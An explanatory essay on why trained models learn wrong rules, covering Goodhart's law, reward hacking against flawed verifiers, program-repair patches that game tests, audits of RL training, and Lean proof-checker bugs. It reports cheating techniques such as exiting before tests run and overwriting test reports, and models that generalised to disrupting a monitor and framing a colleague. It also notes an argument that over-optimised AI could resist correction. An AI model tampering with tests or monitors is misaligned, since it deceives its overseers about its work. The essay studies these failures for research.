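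These findings don't show that perfectly correct rewards would produce reward-seeking. Redwood's models learned from tests that they could tamper with, and the graders in a large commercial training run probably make some errors. If a grader often rewards something other than what users want, a model can earn more reward by learning the difference.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Flawed rewards can also change behaviour that training never rewarded. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on its coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because they had neither the models nor the training details. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment at AISI with open models.

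Researchers gave four models difficult programming problems that allowed three ways to cheat. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

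The table shows how often the Olmo models from the second version misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming. Each row is a separate training run.

| Model | General questions | Questions about AI alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

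One model framed a colleague in most trials, although no reward in training had favoured doing so. Misbehaviour was much rarer on the other tests. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating spreads inconsistently.

Some of the misbehaviour may not come from cheating. The 32B model misbehaved significantly more than a counterpart trained in the same way but with the cheats disabled. The difference was less clear for the worst 7B model, because its counterpart had also drifted towards misbehaviour. The invented documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made two of the four models behave worse, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect.

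Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may generalise from doing bad things to being a bad model. If so, this generalisation should depend on whether the model treats cheating as bad. Anthropic had found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable, an approach called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour. In AISI's version, models disrupted a monitor and framed a colleague most often with such prompts, though the results were unclear.

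The open models may also have been too small, or the cheats too easy to memorise. The rules "use one of these three tricks" and "do whatever passes the tests" earn the same reward, and with only three tricks the first is probably simpler. More varied cheats might make memorising too difficult, as varied sequence lengths did for Kawata and colleagues' network, and so teach the model to cheat in general. Golechha and colleagues expect this would cause more misbehaviour elsewhere, but they haven't tested it.

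## Is Goodhart's law the right explanation?

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though their reward measured exactly what their designers wanted, which is a problem for any explanation that attributes the failure to the measure. People apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any system that scores well and performs badly. But the law explains a failure only if we can use it to predict what would have happened had we trained the system differently, and only if those predictions are better than those of two rival accounts.

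### What each account predicts

If Goodhart's law is the right explanation, optimisation moves towards a wrong solution because that solution scores higher than any better one the learner can reach. Training longer on the same signal should then widen the gap between score and goal. More data of the same kind should help only if the gap comes from chance patterns in the sample. Correcting the signal so that the wrong solution no longer scores higher should close the gap.

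Underdetermination applies when two rules earn the same score. Neither longer training nor more data of the same kind then favors one rule over the other, so repeated runs may end with different rules. Correcting the training signal should help if it makes the rules score differently.

According to the inductive-bias account, the cause lies in the learner, which would learn the shortcut even where the intended rule scores higher. More training or more data may then help, because the intended rule's advantage accumulates, but this could take a very long time. A small correction to the training signal may not be enough. Changing the architecture, optimiser or starting weights should change the result even if the signal stays the same.

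When a shortcut and the intended rule score equally well, inductive bias also helps determine which one the learner adopts. Inductive bias offers a separate explanation only when the learner adopts a shortcut that scores lower than the intended rule.

For RLVR, Moya and colleagues prove that more of the same data can't show which of two accepted answers is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B to a problem. In one possible world only A is correct, and in another only B is. The verifier rewards both answers in both worlds, so both worlds produce the same training records, including gradients, with the same probabilities. A program that uses only those records must treat A the same way in both worlds, so it can't be reliably right in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the records, including a penalty for moving away from the original model, can guarantee to make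 errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer. Checking whether even one accepted answer is correct adds information, because it rules out every possibility inconsistent with the result.

The proof covers every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong. In practice, a person who knows that the train problems require a rule can see that a list is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the training records.

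### How the known cases fit

The table applies these predictions to six cases from earlier sections.

| Case | More training or data of the same kind | Changes to the signal or the learner | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists instead of rules about trains | Reward kept rising while the true score levelled off | A corrected verifier kept the gap near zero | Goodhart's law |
| Running right instead of to the coin | The habit survived 200 million steps on 100,000 levels | Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a lot | Underdetermination |
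| Two ways to sort a list | 40,000 more steps changed no network's method | Different starting weights changed the method | Underdetermination, settled by inductive bias |
| A shortcut that blocks XOR | The shortcut won despite fresh data at every step | More exceptions let simulated networks learn XOR | Inductive bias |
| Addition modulo 113 | The general method replaced memorised answers | Without a penalty on large weights, accuracy didn't jump | Inductive bias |
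| Weak tests for code | The wrong share of rewarded programs stayed level | Stronger tests added 0.20 points on new tasks | Underdetermination |

The XOR case is the hardest to explain with Goodhart's law. Suppose the shortcut is right on 99% of the training examples. The XOR rule is right on all of them, so the training score correctly ranks it higher, and a perfect optimiser would choose it. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that gradient descent can still settle on the shortcut if exceptions are rare enough. On balanced data, where the shortcut is right half the time, the network starts at about 50% by guessing and is still at about 50% after training, because it gets nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut right and nearly all the others wrong. The developers would see training accuracy rise from 50% to 99% without any progress on the goal, though a better optimiser of the same measure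 would have avoided this failure.

The sorting networks are a clearer example of a tie. Gatmiry and colleagues trained them on fresh lists throughout, so neither method's success could be due to a small sample.

In the train problems, the verifier that Helff and colleagues studied gives a correct rule and a list the same reward, so the two also tie wherever a model can find the rule. But the model can write a list for every problem and find a rule only for some. If it finds rules for 60% of the problems, it scores 60% by answering as intended and up to 100% by adding lists for the rest. A model that could find every rule would gain nothing from lists. The same flaw in a verifier can therefore leave a tie for one model and reward cheating in another, depending on what each can do.

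No such general trick worked on the weak coding tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more of these programs tended to be the ones where training later rewarded more errors (rank correlation 0.80). In one of the three families of models, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong fell during training. This is what we would expect if the tests couldn't separate right programs from wrong ones and the mix of the two depended on the original model's habits.

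### The argument from overfitting

The case for applying Goodhart's law more widely starts with overfitting. Training uses a sample in place of new examples, and a smooth loss in place of accuracy, which changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Accuracy on new data at first improves as the loss falls, then levels off, and may get worse while the loss keeps falling. This looks like a strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure effectively enough harms the thing it was meant to measure. Common remedies, such as stopping early or penalising large weights, fit this explanation well.

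A commenter on *Tests make creating AI hard*, an essay about how researchers use benchmarks, also argues that the training objective is only a proxy, and that the test set is there to show when training has over-optimised that proxy.

Making the model much bigger is a remedy that fits Goodhart's law less well. Suppose we fit curves to ten points. A model with four adjustable numbers gives a smooth curve that misses some of the points. A model with ten can pass through every point, but only by swinging wildly in between. A model with 10,000 can also pass through every point, and its curve can be smooth again. The two larger models have the same perfect score on the proxy, so the score can't explain why one is useless and the other is good. They differ because of inductive bias, which determines which of the perfect curves each model settles on.

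Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, extend the argument to shortcuts. They divide a trained model's shortfall from the best possible one into three parts:

- **Approximation error:** no setting of the network's parameters is good enough.
- **Estimation error:** the training data differ from the world in which the model will work.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops short of the best setting for its own data.

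They treat estimation error as a second way of specifying the wrong objective, because the training data define the objective on only some of the possible inputs, and rules that rely on spurious features can satisfy it there.

Estimation error in this sense includes both random sampling error and systematic differences, such as a coin that is always beside the end wall in training. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 cuts the random error to about a tenth, but more data of the same kind won't change the systematic differences. It's fair to call both a misspecified objective, but an engineer needs to know which one is causing a failure.

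Maier and colleagues also argue that harm from further optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Their argument relies on the theory of heavy-tailed errors, in which the measure can exceed the goal by any amount. That theory doesn't directly apply to a score with a ceiling, such as classification accuracy, which can't rise above 100%.

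The advice could also backfire if a rival explanation is correct. If the researchers had stopped training the addition network early, it would have memorised answers but never learned the general method.

### Is the law too broad?

Another commenter on *Tests make creating AI hard* objects that Goodhart's law is broader than overfitting, since its standard examples include adversaries who try to break the proxy. That shows the two aren't the same, but overfitting could still be one kind of Goodhart effect.

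Goodhart's law is too broad a label to guide an engineer by itself, because the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant describe need different remedies. A similar debate follows *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay that looks for a simple model in which optimising a proxy does harm. One reader suggests that machine learning already provides one, because engineers minimise error on the training data when they care about error on new data. The reply is that overfitting fits the essay's model, but most cures for overfitting don't help with Goodhart problems in fields such as management.

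The essay's main example is an old story in which Soviet planners judged factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A held-out test can reveal that a network has memorised its sample, but it won't reveal a shortcut, just as counting a second batch of nails won't reveal that they are too small.

### Does choosing an algorithm change it?

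If a developer tests many finished programs and keeps the one with the highest score, the choice doesn't affect how well that program works. Causal Goodhart, in which someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal, therefore can't occur, but luck can still inflate the highest score. Suppose 1,000 programs are all 80% accurate and we test each on 400 questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the best score will be about 86%, even though the winning program is only as accurate as the others.

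However, gradient descent repeatedly edits one program rather than choosing among finished ones, and an edit can raise the score without improving the ability that the score is supposed to measure. Making an X-ray network more sensitive to a hospital's metal tokens can raise its score this way, much as padding an answer can raise its score from a reward model. One could still describe training as a choice among all possible parameter settings, each with a fixed score and fixed true performance. The objection is right about picking the best of several finished models, but it doesn't settle how to classify training.

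### Why a random start usually helps

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that optimising a proxy from a random starting point will probably do no harm at first. If a nail factory begins with a random mould, the nails are as likely to be too big as too small. When they are far too big, a smaller mould produces more nails and better ones. The trouble begins once the factory has made every improvement that has no drawback, which is called a Pareto optimum. After that, the factory can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. Even this can be worthwhile for a while, if the factory had been making too few.

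This limits when the law applies but doesn't contradict it. Neural networks start with random parameters, so we should expect the score and the goal to improve together before they diverge, as they did in many experiments with reward functions and reward models. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a network that earlier training has optimised heavily, so the trade-offs may begin sooner.

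The XOR network doesn't follow this pattern, because on balanced data it makes no early progress that later training could undo.

### Does the learner have to want the reward?

In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and reach for it. Textbooks often describe the trained agent as trying to maximise its reward, but the robot needn't want reward or even have any notion of it. Selecting for a quantity doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't make that their overriding aim.

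Goodhart's law can apply even if the trained system doesn't pursue reward, because it requires only a process that selects for the score. The CoastRunners agent could circle its lagoon without wanting points. Whether a system pursues reward does matter for predicting what it will do under new conditions. A system that pursued reward would follow it wherever the designers moved it, but the CoinRun agents mostly kept running to the right after the coin had moved.

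A flawed reward also can't reinforce a trick that the system never tries. The theory of extreme selection covers only the candidates with the very highest scores, and a learner that improves step by step may never reach them.

The objection is weaker for language models. They have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about what a grader rewards. Saved versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly favored the grader as training went on, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

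### When longer training helps

The addition network challenges Goodhart's law more directly, because longer training replaced a bad solution with a good one. A defender of the law can reply that the loss on the training pairs was only part of the proxy. Training also penalised large weights, and the general method did better on the two combined. That seems right, but it means that further optimisation of the proxy improved performance on the goal.

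The same combination can also do harm. Networks that could already add went back to memorising when they were trained further on too few examples. Goodhart's law fits this second result well. Both experiments used the same task and the same kind of penalty, but the number of examples determined which solution had the better combined score, and training moved towards that solution each time. More optimisation therefore does not reliably make things worse, even on a single task. Its effect depends on which solution the proxy favours and whether the learner can reach it.

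### Which failures does the law explain?

Under a strict test, Goodhart's law explains a failure only if optimisation itself created the conditions in which the measure failed. CoastRunners meets this test, because the search for points led the agent to a way of playing in which points no longer reflected progress round the course. Over-optimised reward models also meet it, because training pushes the language model towards the answers that the reward model scores too highly. So do the lists of trains and the addition networks retrained on too few examples. In all these cases, the law correctly predicts that further optimisation won't help.

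Goodhart's law doesn't explain the CoinRun result. The researchers chose the coin's new position independently of the agents' training, and the old reward had never distinguished the coin from the end of the level. The stars and moons and the two sorting methods are similar. In these cases the training measure was underdetermined, meaning that more than one rule satisfied it, and inductive bias explains which rule the network learned. Inductive bias alone explains the XOR shortcut, because the measure already favored the intended rule.

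Goodhart's law is a fair description of some failures, but it hasn't been shown to explain them. For example, Zhang's weak tests inflated the reward, but further training didn't increase the share of errors.

Whether Goodhart's law explains the pneumonia detector's failure is harder to judge. The detector's combined score on the two training hospitals exaggerated its diagnostic skill because it could raise that score by using the hospital cue, which fits the Goodhart account. But the researchers varied how informative the cue was, not how hard they optimised, so we don't know whether more training made the exaggeration worse. To find out, researchers would have to record the scores within each hospital throughout training. If those levelled off or fell while the combined score kept rising, Goodhart's law would explain the failure as well as describe it.

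## How far does this limit the search for correct algorithms?

Someone who needs a correct program wants to know whether one that passed a check is right, and usually doesn't mind whether Goodhart's law or inductive bias explains a failure. Years before anyone trained language models against verifiers, researchers who built automatic program repair systems had the same problem of judging programs that had passed a check.

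### Early program repair

An automatic repair system starts with a set of tests and a program that fails at least one of them. It tries changes to the code until some version passes every test. GenProg, a well-known early system, imitates evolution by creating more new versions from those that pass more tests.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which the tests counted as in order.

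In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked whether such cases were typical. They re-examined the patches that three repair systems had produced for 105 defects in real software, and compared them with those from their own system, Kali, which can only remove functionality.

| System | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a patch that gave the right output on every test input | Defects with a correct patch |
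|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's reported successes didn't give the right output on every test input. Some test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally means it didn't crash, and ignored what it printed. For 18 defects, a patch did give the right output on every test input, but only 2 of those defects had a correct patch. Of the 110 GenProg patches that met this standard, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Some patches from the three systems removed features that users wanted or opened new security holes.

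Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed the wrong patches, and it produced no patches. One possible reason is that GenProg couldn't express the right repairs. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Another possible reason is that most defects had just one failing test. The faulty program already passed all the others, so a change that came closer to a repair without completing it didn't raise the score.

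Better tests can therefore stop a search from returning wrong programs without helping it find right ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Opad, a filter that looks for crashes and memory errors. Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to a repair system led to only one more correct repair.

### How strict does a check have to be?

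Suppose a search tries candidates in random order and keeps the first one that passes. Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, and let a be the share of wrong candidates that the check accepts. If the check accepts every correct candidate, the chance that the search returns a correct one is

c / (c + a(1 − c))

Suppose one candidate program in a million is correct, and the check wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand. The search will then return a wrong program about 999 times in 1,000. For it to return a correct program half the time, the check must accept no more than about one wrong candidate in a million. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the search stops at the first candidate that passes. Correct programs are rarer for harder problems, so the check has to be stricter.

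Real repair systems face similar odds. According to Wu and colleagues, Long and Rinard studied two later systems, SPR and Prophet, and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct patches by orders of magnitude. When the systems had a larger space of possible patches to search, they found fewer correct repairs, because they had more candidates to check and came across more wrong patches first.

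Tests can still give a real guarantee if they are a random sample of the inputs that matter. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the search can choose among K programs, the chance that any program this bad passes is at most

K(1 − ε)ᵐ

With a million programs and 1,000 tests, there is less than a 0.2% chance that any program with an error rate above 2% passes them all. This holds however the search uses the tests, as long as the million programs were fixed before the tests were drawn. Longer programs need more tests because there are more possible programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, and the same guarantee for all of them takes about 35,000 tests.

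This standard result in learning theory is weaker than it may seem. A program that fails on 1% of inputs may pass the tests, and so may one that fails only on inputs from another source, as the X-ray network did in Indiana. Programmers also tend to write a few tests for the cases they have in mind rather than choose tests at random.

### Code that passes its tests today

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but developers still judge many of those patches by tests written for another purpose. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the tests come from the change that originally resolved each issue. Developers wrote them to check that one change, not to distinguish every correct solution from every incorrect one.

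In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. They first used a language model to write tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents on the public ranking had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. These agents used models from 2025, so the rejection rate may differ for current models.

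One issue was a request to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the official solution converts the password first. The original tests used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. These patches fail if the password is a number. It is debatable whether they are wrong, because Yu and colleagues don't mention passwords of other types in their summary of the issue.

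That uncertainty affects the whole figure. Wu and colleagues note that the SWE-ABS team found 53 tasks where their new tests required some peculiarity of the official solution, and corrected or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Some rejected patches may still be valid. But an earlier set of added tests, UTBoost, had lowered the top agent's score by only one point, so the number of errors found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

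Even people can find it hard to decide whether a patch is correct. In an audit called PatchDiff, researchers compared 877 passing patches with the official solutions on new inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. They examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Agents also write their own tests and revise their code until it passes them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks that measured how often patches that passed the generated tests failed hidden ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this share rose from 21.8% before revision to 25.5% afterwards, and for GPT-4o it rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. Revision also gave Claude some correct patches, but most of its apparent progress was false. After revision, 22 more of its patches passed the generated tests, but only 8 more passed the hidden tests as well.

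Generated tests are often too weak for this job. In another benchmark, SWEPatchTest, the best configuration produced tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the official solution in 59.3% of tasks. The tests also accepted every patch labelled correct and rejected every patch labelled incorrect in only 9.2% of tasks. That standard is strict, because a single misjudged patch counts as a failure. The labels also come from the official tests.

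### What training records can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training produces the same records whichever of the verifier's accepted answers are correct, so a developer cannot use those records to identify wrong answers that the verifier accepted. This holds even if the records include every prompt, answer and verdict, along with all the model's parameters and gradients, as long as the verdicts are the only information about correctness. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so only the accepted answers are in doubt.

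The proof follows training step by step. If two runs start with the same parameters and random numbers, the model gets the same prompt and writes the same answer, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the parameters change in the same way. The records therefore match after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. Any alarm that uses only these records goes off equally often whether or not accepted errors exist, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

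Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. If a labelling marks some accepted answers correct and others wrong, swapping all the labels gives another labelling that also contains errors. Any verdict a monitor gives on a particular answer is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its error probabilities under the two labellings therefore add up to 1, so under at least one of them it does no better than tossing a coin.

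The same swap shows why no adjustment based on the records can be guaranteed to make errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. Swapping the labels turns the errors into the correct answers but leaves the adjustment unchanged, so an adjustment with this guarantee would have to make the same answers both rarer and not rarer.

The usual penalty for KL divergence from the original model can't guarantee this either, but it does limit the damage. If the divergence is K, the probability of an accepted error can differ from its original value by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. A model that rarely made accepted errors at the start will therefore not make them very often while K is small. But the penalty can't drive the error rate down, and if training has already made correct answers more common than they were in the original model, a pull back towards that model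 makes errors more common again.

A monitor can succeed if it relies on knowledge of the task, as the renaming test does for the train problems, but it will fail on tasks where that knowledge is false. Letting the verifier reject some correct answers doesn't remove the difficulty, because it only adds possible labellings.

### What audits add

Moya and colleagues use audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted answer is really correct, to adjust the model's updates during training. From the audited errors, they calculate the change in parameters that would make those errors less likely. They remove any part of this change that would affect how fast total acceptance grows, and add the rest to the normal update as a correction. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction doesn't affect total acceptance, any probability it takes from errors must go to correct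 answers.

They prove that this reduces errors and increases correct answers if the audits cover every error the model makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors. Partial audits can also work if the errors they reveal point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

In the experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copies of the hint and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO.

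| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| GRPO with all accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but nearly all of this apparent success was false. The audits reversed this, and they kept most of their benefit when they covered only a quarter of accepted answers.

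This was a favourable case for audits because the model used only one shortcut. Every audited error called for the same correction, and that correction applied to every prompt. If each error were specific to its own problem, like the wrong programs in Zhang's study, auditing one would probably help less with the others. The audits were also always right. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would be very expensive if experts had to do it.

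Checking a finished model takes much less work. If someone audits 300 randomly chosen answers that the verifier accepted and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong. This bound applies only to that model on that kind of problem, and it would no longer hold after further training against the same verifier.

### Testing the verifier before training

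Some of a verifier's mistakes are easy to find in advance. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs to see which cause trouble. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers by generating wrong answers of known types and counting how many each verifier accepted.

Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers with realistic mistakes, such as treating the first number in a response as the final answer. These verifiers accepted 83% of wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% in calls to software tools and 56% in code. Stricter versions accepted none of the same wrong answers. A few specific repairs accounted for most of the improvement. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of accepted errors from 100 of 120 to 28, and checking the number more exactly eliminated the rest.

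Faults like these can be found quickly. In 94 of 100 trials, a blind search over a fixed list of answer templates needed at most two attempts to find one that the arithmetic verifier wrongly accepted. A simple optimiser trained against this verifier ended with an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers passed the strict version.

These verifiers were made faulty on purpose, so the rates don't measure how faulty real ones are. Ray also tested an existing tool, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All ten mentioned the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, and many people would accept them. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 wrong answers it was given, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so a perfect score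 on such a test may not show that a tool can recognise wrong answers.

Fuzzing avoids the limits that Moya and colleagues describe because the person who generates an answer already knows whether it is right. But fuzzing finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to generate, and training may produce others.

### Should there be a general limit on optimisation?

Maier and colleagues use the theory of heavy-tailed errors to argue for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI. Hard optimisation would be safe if the error had a thinner tail than the goal, but they think this is unlikely because such systems can go wrong in so many ways. They add that capable agents score better if they stay switched on and gain resources, so a system optimised too far might resist correction, and its developers could permanently lose control of it.

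The step about tails is the weakest, because the theorems cover only particular families of distributions and nobody has measured the relevant tail for a general-purpose system. Maier and colleagues themselves say that its shape is unknowable. Not knowing the shape is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case the likely one.

The proposed limit is also hard to apply in practice. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model, but without knowing the turning point, developers cannot tell whether a given limit comes before or after it. They can sometimes notice the turning point as they pass it. In the experiment with trains, the scores on the faulty verifier and the renaming test separated at about step 250, and anyone watching both could have stopped there. This works only if a second, better check exists and the damage is reversible.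 Maier and colleagues worry most about cases where neither is true, and the argument for a margin of safety is stronger in those cases.

A general limit on optimisation would be a mistake for the narrower task of finding correct algorithms, because how much optimisation is safe depends on the check. Some problems have a check so nearly complete that we can optimise against it as hard as we like.

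### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small part of the system, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and a few basic axioms. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how many millions of attempts failed first. In the earlier formula, a is almost zero, so an accepted proof can be trusted even when correct proofs are extremely rare.

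The strongest example so far is an algorithm for 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each involving at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Many results in computer science relied on this hypothesis.

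In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and its running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without any human input. The result has a formal proof in Lean.

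The model that found the algorithm may rely on shortcuts in its own reasoning, but they don't affect the proof, which is about the algorithm rather than the network. This avoids much of the trouble with training, because developers don't need a network to contain the intended algorithm if it can write the algorithm down and prove that it works.

People searching for correct algorithms still need to ask for the right thing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever store a problem large enough to benefit. This does not affect the theorem, which is about how running time grows as n tends to infinity. But an engineer who had asked for "a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT" in the hope of a faster program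 would have received a correct proof without any gain in speed.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. GenProg's program, which always returns an empty list, meets that requirement, and one could prove this in Lean. Adding the condition that the output contain exactly the same items as the input completes the specification. Most software has no complete specification, and nobody knows how to write one for recognising pneumonia.

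Having a model write the specification as well doesn't solve this. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a patch for code that converts text to numbers. The tests checked only a case where the result should be a Double, Java's type for decimal numbers. The generated patch always returned a Double or an error, and the generated formal specification also required a Double. Both were wrong in the same way, so a valid proof that the patch met its specification would not have shown that the patch was correct.

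Mathematics has similar cases. P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The public project *p-neq-np-lean* claims a machine-verified proof in Lean that P ≠ NP. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite result, also verified in Lean. Unless Lean is at fault, at least one of them assumes something false or proves something other than what it claims. *p-neq-np-lean* adds two axioms, which its developers describe as classical results. Lean accepts added axioms without proof, so its check shows only that the conclusion holds if the axioms are true as written.

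*P vs NP*, another project on the same question, found such a fault in its own work when it used Lean to prove that several of its earlier assumptions were false. The assumptions were worded so broadly that they also covered formulas with a whole table of answers built in. Since anything follows from a false assumption, the results derived from them proved nothing, although every step was valid.

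People therefore have to read the statements, but this is far less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release where a reader checks twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses what was intended, though its bound on the running time is somewhat weaker than the paper's.

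### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and researchers found several ways to fool Lean in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the bug to prove any statement, but only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

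The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, didn't have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different one in Nanoda, so it passed both checkers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts this and adds that other proof assistants have had such bugs too. The developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

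A fault outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's usual marks of approval beside it. The cause was a flaw in a basic function for cutting up text. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

In all these cases, people found or published the flaw and the developers could repair it. Such bugs would be more dangerous in a training run that used Lean as its verifier. Once a proof system accepts one contradiction, it will accept a proof of anything, so one trick would earn full reward on every problem. In the multiplication experiment, training was most likely to reinforce the kind of wrong answer that passed on every problem. A model would first have to find the trick by chance. That used to be very unlikely, but it is less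 so now that language models help people find such bugs. During training, nobody would report the bug unless they read the proofs or ran them through other checkers.
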